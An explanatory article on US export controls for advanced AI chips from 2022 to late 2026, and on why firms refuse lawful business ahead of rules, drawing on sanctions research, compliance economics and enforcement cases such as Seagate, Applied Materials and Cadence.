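# Anticipatory Overcompliance with AI Export Controls: Why Firms Restrict Business Before the Rules Require It, and What That Does to Policy

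## What do AI export controls require, and what counts as going beyond them?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to the chips that train and run the most capable AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules.

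Firms often refuse business that export controls still allow. A chipmaker may drop a customer it could lawfully supply, or a cloud company may turn away Chinese tenants when renting to them needs no licence. This is overcompliance if the firm would otherwise want the business and refuses it because of current or possible future rules. It is anticipatory if the firm refuses because it expects a rule or an enforcement action to reach that business later. Telling overcompliance from ordinary compliance means knowing fairly exactly what the law required on a given day, and BIS has changed the rules on AI chips many times in four years.

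### How a US control works

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a deal needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it.

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so quoting its speed at that precision would not change its TPP. The most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some slower chips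 with high computing power for their size.

The rules sort destinations into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Macau has the same status in the chip rules. The chip rules also apply to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters is in one of these places. For example, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company is treated as a Chinese-headquartered buyer. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that exporters may not supply with specified items without a licence.

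Some controls depend on how an item will be used. Under these, an exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the use. The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials may infer it from an exporter's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

American jurisdiction also extends to goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad falls under the EAR if it was made with certain US technology, software or equipment and is going somewhere the rule covers. The version for advanced chips, as set out in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, defines these conditions as the "product scope" and the "destination scope" and requires an item to meet both. The destination scope is now worldwide. Since the leading chip factories all use American tools, a Taiwanese foundry (a firm that manufactures chips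 designed by others) is bound in much the same way as a seller in California.

A licence requirement is different from a ban. BIS reviews some applications on their merits and applies a presumption of denial to others, which makes them very unlikely to succeed.

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

The first broad AI chip rule came on 7 October 2022. BIS later summarised it as controls on certain advanced chips, transactions for supercomputers and dealings with some Entity List firms, along with controls on equipment and other items for making semiconductors. On 17 October 2023, BIS issued rules that it described as reinforcing the 2022 controls, covering more chips and more countries. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced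 Chips* noted that foundries now needed a licence before shipping chips to those firms. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips applied to Chinese-headquartered buyers wherever they operated. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and new foreign direct product rules.

Two further rules came out on consecutive days in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers, and quotas for many countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at a TPP of 790,000,000 per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025,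 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month BIS, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

The other January rule did take effect. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, addresses the problem that a foundry sees a design and a customer's name but may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the order. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, described how that presumption could be overcome at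 the time. The designer could hold approved status with the US government. Otherwise, the foundry could check the chip itself, or an approved packaging company (one that tests and encases finished chips) could confirm that it had fewer than a set number of transistors, 30 billion by default. Smaller designers without approved status mostly relied on these two checks.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened one control by moving Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review when they go from the United States to buyers in China. The chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the goods, and the buyer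 must screen its own remote users. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere, so an H200 bound for Shanghai could get an individual review, while the same chip bound for the Shanghai firm's data centre in Malaysia would almost certainly be refused.

Some sellers apparently did not think the Malaysian sale needed a licence. The diffusion rule had rewritten parts of the earlier controls, and when BIS stopped enforcing it, companies disagreed about which requirements remained. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the November 2023 requirement had been in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS presented it as no change,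 and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips already installed "until further notice", but did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

These rules all governed the movement of chips, not remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import H100 chips could therefore rent them in Singapore, even in large numbers.

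BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended that for large users. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. (The text has "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules have "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

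Its main provision is an end-use control, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant" volume of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 each, the same TPP per chip that the Perkins Coie figures for the diffusion rule imply (790,000,000 spread over 50,000 chips). The strongest chip that qualifies for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule has a TPP of just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. The threshold is about 1.5 per cent of the computing power the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country, and far below the size of the clusters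 on which leading developers train their models.

Chips spread over several buildings are counted together if the buildings are "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources and workloads as one system. If a data centre with lawfully purchased chips later starts serving Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if that company played no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping and social media sites, are exempt.

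The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a prohibited buyer after a sale that looked lawful. Exporters that report the sale do not need this licence if the buyer has a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. BIS may add countries, and it threatens import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

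The rule closes most of the ways foundries could overcome the 2025 presumption. If a chip designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries, or in a group of countries of concern that includes China and Russia, a check by the foundry or an approved packager is no longer enough, and only chips from approved or authorised designers can still overcome the presumption. According to 이, the rule targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in Southeast Asia and split an AI chip into pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. TSMC, the largest foundry, and its competitors had no transition period to sort their customers. The rule also removes the defunct diffusion rule from the regulations.

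### What counts as going beyond the rules

Research on economic sanctions has the fullest vocabulary for overcompliance. Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023) defines it as refraining from an otherwise desirable transaction that has some link to a sanctioned country or person but that the law does not prohibit. Verdier limits his analysis to sanctions but adds that much of it may apply to export controls. A US sanction bars certain parties from certain transactions with certain people, and he finds that firms go beyond the law in all three respects.

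Some firms overcomply by refusing transactions that the rules allow. A bank does so when it ends all its business with a Russian bank although sanctions forbid only particular accounts. In the chip trade, a supplier does so when it stops all sales to a Chinese company, including sales of parts that need no licence. A cloud firm did so if it refused to rent computing power to Chinese customers in 2024, when the law covered chips but not rentals.

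A firm goes beyond the rules when it refuses a customer they do not cover. Verdier's example is a bank that drops a company because one shareholder is under sanctions, although the company itself is not. A chip seller does the same when it refuses a Singaporean start-up because it has a Chinese founder or minority investor, since the rules depend on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Dropping a whole class of customers or countries in this way is called de-risking, a term that began with banks and money-laundering rules.

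Some firms overcomply by following another country's rules that do not bind them, as when a European bank applies American sanctions to a deal with no American link. This happens less with chips than with sanctions, because sanctions mostly bind US persons, whereas export controls follow the goods. The foreign direct product rule also extends those controls to most foreign makers of advanced chips. A Dutch or Japanese firm that seems to be restricting sales voluntarily may be subject to the EAR, so one has to check whether it is before calling its refusal overcompliance.

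Export controls need a fourth dimension, time. Verdier treats the expectation of wider sanctions as a motive for overcompliance. With chips, the date also determines whether a refusal is overcompliance at all, because the same refusal can be voluntary one month and compulsory the next. In the summer before the November 2026 rule, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that the rule was nearly done. A data-centre operator that ended a large Chinese contract in October gave up lawful revenue knowing that a rule was probably coming. An operator that refuses a small Chinese tenant today, well under the threshold, is practising post-rule overcompliance, which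 means refusing more than a rule already in force requires. The opposite behaviour is designing to the threshold, which means changing a product or a deal so that it falls just outside a control, as an operator does if it caps its Chinese customers at 700 H100s.

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of business. The refusals are illustrations, and each assumes the firm would otherwise have wanted the sale.

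| Business | What US law required | A refusal that goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an H100 or H200 to a buyer in China | A licence since October 2022; case-by-case review of exports from the United States since 15 January 2026, under conditions | Also refusing to sell the buyer chips that need no licence |
| Selling the same chip to a Chinese firm's unit in Malaysia | A licence since 17 November 2023, with a presumption of denial | Also refusing a Malaysian firm that has a Chinese minority investor |
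| Renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese firm | No licence until 19 November 2026; since then, a licence above a TPP of 12,000,000 | Ending a 1,000-chip contract in October 2026, or refusing a 300-chip tenant in December |
| Selling chips to a Malaysian firm for its own use | No requirement that BIS enforced until 19 November 2026; a licence since then | Halting all Malaysian sales in August 2026 |
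| Making a 7-nanometre chip for a Singaporean designer without approved status | From January 2025, a presumption that a foundry's or packager's check could overcome; since 19 November 2026, no such check | Turning the designer away in 2025 without trying the check |

Whether a firm went beyond export controls depends on what the law required of it on the date it acted, what it did, and whether a private government order or informal pressure explains any difference.

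Even what the law requires can stay unclear for a long time. A supplier that turned down a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary in early 2026 may have believed it was being cautious, but on the reading BIS gave on 31 May, it was obeying a rule two and a half years old. The diffusion rule presents the reverse problem, because it was formally part of the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. The sensible baseline in that case is the law as BIS had said it would apply it, since nobody risked a penalty for ignoring the rest. The legal status of remote access before November 2026 is harder to settle. Wiley's lawyers read the old opinions as leaving it lawful, but Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies. If BIS's view prevails, some refusals that now look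 voluntary were in fact required.

Identifying overcompliance also requires establishing exactly what the firm did, because press reports tend to say that a company has "cut off" a customer when it has only paused one product line or stopped taking new orders. Firms also drop customers for commercial reasons. A chipmaker that cannot fill its American orders loses nothing by refusing a Chinese one, so that refusal does not count as overcompliance. A firm that declines to apply for a licence is a borderline case, because the sale is unlawful without one but the firm is free to apply. Not applying is realistic where BIS presumes denial, but where BIS reviews applications case by case, as it now does for large remote-access customers, a firm that never applies is giving up business it might have kept.

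Whether the government pressed a firm to stop selling is the hardest question for an outsider to answer. BIS can send a firm an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for stated business, without publishing any rule. A firm that stops selling because of such a letter is complying with the law, even if the decision looks voluntary. A telephone call from an official creates no legal duty, so a firm that stops selling in response is still overcomplying, though it is acting on a request rather than guessing at a future rule. Because the letters are private, the public often learns of one only when a listed company discloses it to investors, and a case that first looked like anticipation may then have to be reclassified as compliance.

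## Why would a firm give up sales that the law still allows?

In the simplest economic account, a firm learns what export controls allow and makes every profitable lawful sale. Verdier calls this "sanctions optimization" and gives six reasons why firms fall short of it: unclear law, unpredictable enforcement, the chance that the rules will expand, overlapping national rules, the cost of checking, and reputation. All six apply to AI chips. The chance of expansion matters most here, because it can lead a firm to refuse business that is clearly lawful today.

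### Doubts about the rules in force

A firm can read a rule carefully and still not know whether it covers a sale, as chip sellers found with Chinese companies' Malaysian subsidiaries. The November 2026 rule raises similar questions. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese tenants at each of two sites. If the sites count as "linked data centres", the combined 1,000 chips exceed the threshold of about 760; otherwise, each site is below it. A small operator may find it cheaper to drop a tenant than to pay lawyers for an opinion that might turn out wrong.

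A firm with a good legal argument may still fear that officials will read the rules more broadly, and the courts offer little protection. Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to show that BIS plainly exceeded its powers. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success. Cloud companies had this worry before November 2026, despite BIS's old opinions on renting out computing power. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal warned in *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) that BIS had signalled that existing end-use controls might reach companies that rented out chips for training AI models.

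An investigation can have the same effect as a broad reading of the law. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. A request for records does not prohibit sales, but a seller that has received one can hardly claim later that it had no reason for suspicion. The regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so further sales might have been unlawful, and it is hard to say whether Nvidia was overcomplying or simply complying.

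Verdier adds that firms that go right up to the legal limit can end up worse off. Foreign banks once removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages, arguing that their staff had already checked the payments and that the names would only cause needless delays. American authorities treated this as evasion and fined many of the banks heavily. An operator that caps its Chinese tenants at 700 H100s is within the law, but the cap could look like evasion because an evader would start the same way.

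### Overlapping rules, the cost of checking, and reputation

A firm that falls under several countries' rules usually follows the strictest. The US also penalizes foreign companies. The German firm Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to the Chinese company Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Alvarez & Marsal noted in April 2026 that Chinese authorities kept the final decision on H200 chip imports and had not settled the conditions, so a seller with a US licence could still be unable to deliver.

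Conflicting rules can also lead firms to hide their reasons. European law forbids European companies from obeying certain US sanctions. Verdier cites research suggesting that some companies therefore leave Cuba or Iran entirely and cite money-laundering or reputational risk as the reason. A chip supplier with factories or customers in China has a similar reason not to say it is acting because of American rules.

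Checking customers is expensive even when the rule is clear. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises data-centre operators to confirm that a customer has the technical ability to use the chips it wants, log who connects and from where, and write audit rights into contracts. Much of that work costs the same for a 20-chip tenant as for a 500-chip tenant. A chip seller would have an even harder job, adding up its customers' Chinese business across sites. A flat ban is easier to check. On 17 November, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia was warning customers of their legal exposure if they served Chinese clients. Nine days later, Stan (2026) described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* a CNBC report that sellers were refusing chips to neoclouds (smaller companies that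 mainly rent out AI chips) if any capacity went to Chinese firms.

Reputation can make even licensed sales unattractive. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 powerful AI chips to companies with links to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department had approved those sales. A company that saw this might decide that a licence protects it from prosecution but not from scrutiny by Congress.

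Moral pressure seems to matter less for chips than it did for Russia. Stępień and Truskolaski (2026), in *Why Do Companies Overcomply With Sanctions*, surveyed 610 smaller Polish, German and American firms affected by the trade restrictions on Russia. The strongest drivers of overcompliance were ethical, including pressure from employees and the firms' own codes of conduct. But those firms were reacting to a heavily reported invasion, and few employees are likely to feel as strongly about a Chinese shopping site renting servers in Malaysia. The survey also did not cover the large companies that dominate the chip trade.

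### Why expected expansion matters most

A firm may refuse a sale that the law clearly allows because it expects the controls to expand, and firms in this trade have good reason to expect that. BIS has rewritten the AI chip rules repeatedly since 2022, mostly to tighten them. Its November 2026 rule applied to data centres already in operation and gave those over the threshold 90 days to get a licence. Companies had warning of that rule, because the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 that January for a bill to control remote access.

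About two weeks before the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had been telling cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on five sources. Nvidia's staff gave the instructions orally and applied them worldwide, but only to future contracts. No published rule limited such rentals at the time. The rule that followed based its threshold on computing power, not share of business. An operator that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies would have met Nvidia's condition but exceeded the new threshold five times over. A firm that tries to anticipate a rule can therefore lose sales and still fail to meet it.

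A firm that expects a ban may sell faster or look for a way round it instead of refusing sales. A ban that starts next year does not normally make this year's sale illegal, so a supplier that gets paid on delivery has a reason to hurry. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, foresaw in spring 2020 that the government might restrict sales to SMIC, China's leading foundry. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company planned to finish some machines in South Korea and ship them to China from there. When BIS sent it an is-informed letter about SMIC that September, a manager told staff "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company also applied for licences, but it feared that foreign rivals would take the business while it waited.

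Refusal makes more sense when a firm has to spend money now and earn it back over years. Suppose an operator buys $30 million of chips for one Chinese tenant, which will pay $10 million a year, after running costs, for five years. If the rules don't change, the operator makes $20 million. But if each year there is a 20 per cent chance that a new rule ends the contract before the tenant pays, expected income falls to about $27 million and the contract loses money on average. At a 10 per cent chance, expected income is about $37 million and the contract is still worth signing. The break-even point is about 17 per cent. If the operator could quickly rent the same chips to somebody else at the same price, the new rule would cost it very little. The risk of loss is greatest for equipment, buildings and custom chips that only the Chinese customer would want.

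### When vague rules make firms too careful

Economists have a formal model of how firms respond to unclear law. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) applies it to legal questions, and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics.

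In a simple model, a firm chooses its exposure x, such as the number of chips it rents to Chinese tenants. Its profit is B(x), the probability that officials find a violation is P(x), and the penalty is D. To maximise B(x) − P(x)·D, the firm adds chips as long as the profit on one more chip, B′(x), exceeds the increase in the expected penalty, P′(x)·D.

With a bright line, P is zero up to the limit and one beyond it, assuming that officials catch every breach. The firm goes exactly to the limit if the penalty exceeds the profit from going past it. Blurring the line encourages the firm to take on more business because it may get away with going too far, but also to take on less because each step back lowers its chance of having to pay the penalty at all.

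Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips and earns $10,000 more per chip by renting to a Chinese tenant than to anyone else. Its best guess is that the legal limit is 800 chips, and it pays a fixed penalty if it turns out to have exceeded the limit.

| What the operator believes about the limit | Chips it rents to Chinese tenants if the penalty is $3 million | Chips it rents to them if the penalty is $5 million |
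|---|---|---|
| Exactly 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Anywhere from 600 to 1,000, all equally likely | 1,000 | 600 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1,600, all equally likely | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the limit could be anywhere from 600 to 1,000 chips, each chip past 600 adds a 1-in-400 chance of a violation. With a $5 million penalty, each of those chips adds $12,500 in expected penalties, more than it earns, so the operator stops at 600, 200 short of the likely limit. With a $3 million penalty, each adds $7,500, less than it earns, so the operator rents out every chip. If the limit could be almost anywhere, one more chip adds so little risk that even the $5 million penalty does not deter the operator.

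Firms overcomply when they know roughly where the line is and a slight breach brings a large penalty. Calfee and Craswell's general condition for this is F′(x\*)·L(x\*) > [1 − F(x\*)]·L′(x\*), where x\* is the socially best level of the activity, F is the chance that a court holds the firm liable, and L is the harm it must then pay for. The left side is what the firm gains by making liability less likely. The right side is the part of the extra harm it expects not to pay for. If a violator paid only for the harm beyond the legal limit, a slight breach would cost almost nothing, and uncertainty would only make firms too bold. If a violator pays for all the harm, a firm may be too cautious even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Risk aversion makes it more cautious still.

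Export penalties seem to be the kind that makes firms cautious, because the legal maximum depends on the value of the whole transaction, not on how far it exceeded a threshold. But enforcers with limited resources may pursue the worst offenders first, as Baker and Raskolnikov argue in their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. That makes a slight breach less dangerous than the legal maximum suggests. In their full paper, *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, they also find that more uncertainty may change a firm's behaviour only a little while clearly reducing its profits. They use this to explain why large companies will accept a less favourable rule if it is clear.

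### What a violation costs

Often a firm is deciding whether to take a deal at all. Suppose the deal is worth V, the firm's profit margin is r, and the penalty for a violation is twice the deal's value. The firm gains rV and expects to lose p × 2V, where p is the chance that officials find a violation. It should refuse the deal when p is greater than r/2. A firm with a 60 per cent margin should therefore refuse when the chance exceeds 30 per cent, a firm with a 10 per cent margin when it exceeds 5 per cent, and a firm with a 2 per cent margin when it exceeds 1 per cent.

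This may explain why a bank or a server assembler might pull out of a deal before a chip designer does. On a $10 million order, a designer with a 60 per cent margin earns $6 million and an assembler with a 2 per cent margin earns $200,000, but either could face a $20 million penalty. If officials base a bank's penalty on the full value of the deal, a bank handling the payment for a 0.5 per cent fee should refuse once the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.25 per cent. The bank also knows less than the designer or the assembler about what is being shipped.

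A firm can be held liable for an export violation it did not know about. BIS charged the courier FedEx in 2011 with aiding and abetting six unlicensed exports, and in 2017 with 53 more. FedEx paid $370,000 and then $500,000. It then sued, arguing that a company carrying some 15 million packages a day could not be held liable for helping in a violation it did not know about. The D.C. Circuit upheld BIS's strict-liability reading, under which BIS need not prove knowledge in civil cases. Verdier concludes that leaving a market may sometimes be the only practical way for such a business to control its risk. But in the 2017 case, BIS alleged that FedEx's software flagged a customer only if the name exactly matched the Entity List, and better software would cost less than leaving a country. The penalties were also very small for a company of that size.

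Other penalties have been much larger. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In three recent settlements, penalties ranged from about a quarter of the sales to the legal maximum. The last column shows how likely a penalty must be for a firm with a 10 per cent margin to do better by refusing the sale, if it expects to pay the same share of sales as in that settlement.

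| Company | Sales in question | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales | Break-even chance at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% | 37% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | 5% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | 20% |

Seagate, which makes hard disk drives, kept supplying Huawei after a new foreign direct product rule took effect in August 2020, while its only two competitors stopped. According to BIS (2023), Seagate shipped more than 7.4 million drives, and the $300 million penalty was more than twice its estimated profit on them. Seagate could still have expected to profit from the sales if it had thought the chance of such a penalty was, say, one in three.

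BIS imposed the statutory maximum penalty on Applied Materials for sending ion implanters, machines used in making chips, to SMIC through Korea without a licence (BIS 2026). The penalty was the second-highest in the agency's history. After cooperating, Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy (Law360, *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*).

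Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, faced criminal as well as civil charges. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and over $95 million in civil penalties. Because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the net total was a little over $140 million.

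Officials want firms to expect tougher enforcement. A senior BIS official complained to Congress in 2026 that companies treat penalties as "a mere cost of doing business", according to Alvarez & Marsal, and BIS wants ten years instead of five to bring cases. The Commerce and Justice departments say that export control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. They do not explain how they measured this, and the figure can hardly refer to total penalties, since Seagate's alone came to $300 million under Biden. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that government training and outreach, which help firms work out what the rules require, have slowed while penalties have risen.

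### What the break-even sum leaves out

The r/2 rule ignores the penalty that large exporters probably fear most. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from trading in goods covered by US export rules. It gave Seagate a five-year order but suspended it, to take effect only if the company broke the terms of its settlement. Suppose a chip designer earns $10 billion a year from exports and sees a 1-in-1,000 chance that a doubtful $10 million sale will cost it a year of that income. The expected loss is $10 million, more than the $6 million it would earn on the sale. For an assembler with export profits of $20 million a year, the expected loss would be only $20,000. So the designer may well give up such sales first, despite its better margin.

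The calculation also treats a firm as one person, though its employees have different incentives. Export control officers gain little from a good sale but can lose their jobs over a bad one, and individuals who wilfully break the rules can go to prison. The compliance staff and executives responsible for Applied Materials' shipments no longer work at the company. Salespeople have the opposite incentives. Cadence's staff in China earned commissions for meeting sales targets, and some of them hid the university's identity from the company's compliance staff. Firms with thin margins are not always cautious either, as the prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro suggests.

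### Telling anticipation from other motives

A firm may also drop Chinese customers because demand is weak, because it wants to please the officials who decide on its licences, or because it has better customers elsewhere. Its announcement could be the same in each case, but other evidence should help distinguish these reasons.

One test is whether anyone gave up business they wanted. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes a reaction to Nvidia's 51 per cent condition: "It will definitely hurt business." This is good evidence that the condition hurts cloud providers, but much weaker evidence that it hurts Nvidia, which may lose nothing if other customers buy the same chips. Nvidia may have been preparing for a rule, seeking goodwill in Washington, or both, and the reported instructions fit either explanation.

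The pattern of refusals can also help identify a firm's motive. A firm facing weak demand should cut its least profitable customers wherever they are. A firm expecting a rule should cut the customers the rule would cover soon after hearing about it, and keep similar customers outside its scope. If the government then drops the rule, the firm should resume sales. The collapse of the diffusion rule in May 2025 offers such a test, because a supplier that had held back from countries facing quotas lost its reason to do so. A firm trying to please officials needs them to notice its refusals, and it has less reason to resume sales while it still needs their approval.

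A firm that stops selling shortly before a new control may not be anticipating it. Cadence stopped supplying Phytium, a Chinese chip company, in March 2021, the month before BIS put Phytium on the Entity List. Cadence's plea documents show that it stopped only after an internal compliance review. Phytium had close ties to the military university that Cadence had been supplying illegally, and Cadence had agreed the previous October to let Phytium take over the university's contracts.

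## What does research on economic sanctions show?

A single firm's motive for refusing a sale is rarely clear. Economists who study sanctions can compare thousands of trade flows and check whether sales fell for goods that no rule covered, or before a rule took effect. Their results give the best idea of how large overcompliance can be in total, but most of the studies cannot show why a particular firm stopped selling.

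### Losses in goods that no government had banned

In 2014, 37 countries imposed narrow sanctions on Russia over Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine. They froze the assets of some officials and institutions, limited borrowing by five large Russian financial institutions, and banned exports of arms, some oil equipment and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. That August, Russia responded by banning imports of many Western foods.

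Crozet and Hinz (2017), in *Friendly fire*, estimated how much trade each side lost in the sanctions dispute between Russia and the West. They used monthly trade data for 78 countries from 2012 to 2015 and a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them. They measured the loss as the gap between predicted and actual trade. By the end of 2015, Western countries had lost about $44 billion of exports to Russia, only 9 per cent of it in foods that Russia had banned. The estimate excludes goods that Western governments had restricted, so the other 91 per cent, almost $40 billion, was in goods that neither side had banned.

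The published version, Crozet and Hinz (2020), puts the Western loss at $42 billion and still finds that most of it was in goods Russia had not banned. The estimate of Russia's loss changed more, from $70 billion to $53 billion, so the totals depend a good deal on the model.

Crozet and Hinz used French customs records to determine when sales to Russia fell. For 5,746 firms that exported to Russia, they compared each firm's sales of a product there with its sales of the same product to 15 other countries in the region.

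| Period | Measures in force | Fall in export value, goods neither side banned | Fall in export value, foods Russia banned in August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 to February 2014 | None | 14% | No clear change |
| March to July 2014 | Western asset freezes and travel bans | 19% | 37% |
| August to December 2014 | Western trade and financial restrictions; Russian food ban | 22% | 89% |

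Exports of unbanned goods had already fallen 14 per cent before any government acted. Exporters may have been anticipating sanctions, but an exporter who doubts that a customer in a country close to war will pay has reason to hold back even if it expects no sanctions.

Crozet and Hinz tested whether the decline came from Russian shoppers turning against Western products or from problems with trade finance. A consumer boycott should have reduced sales of consumer goods and luxury brands more than other sales, but it did not show up in the data. The larger falls were in products that exporters tend to sell on letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment once the exporter has met the terms of the contract. This suggests that banks were a large part of the problem. Crozet and Hinz had no data on how French exporters were paid, so they used Turkish records to work out which products rely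 on letters of credit. Some banks had evidently come to doubt that they could still process payments and issue letters of credit, because in December 2014 the European Commission published guidance, in response to questions, confirming that European firms could do so.

An exporter that loses a lawful sale because its bank will not handle the payment is not overcomplying, though the bank may be. Some payment problems also came directly from the sanctions, which weakened the Russian banks on the other side of these deals. A good part of the $40 billion was therefore not overcompliance.

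*Smart or Smash?* (Besedeš, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2023) found much less spillover. It studied 29 episodes of European and United Nations financial sanctions that Germany applied between 2001 and 2020. German financial flows with the target countries roughly halved. Goods exports fell by 24 per cent on average, but the entire decline came from 13 episodes in which governments also restricted some exports, mostly military equipment and materials for weapons. Where governments only froze assets, German trade in goods did not measurably change, although exports of services still fell by about a third. The study concluded that the sanctions mostly reduced the activity they targeted.

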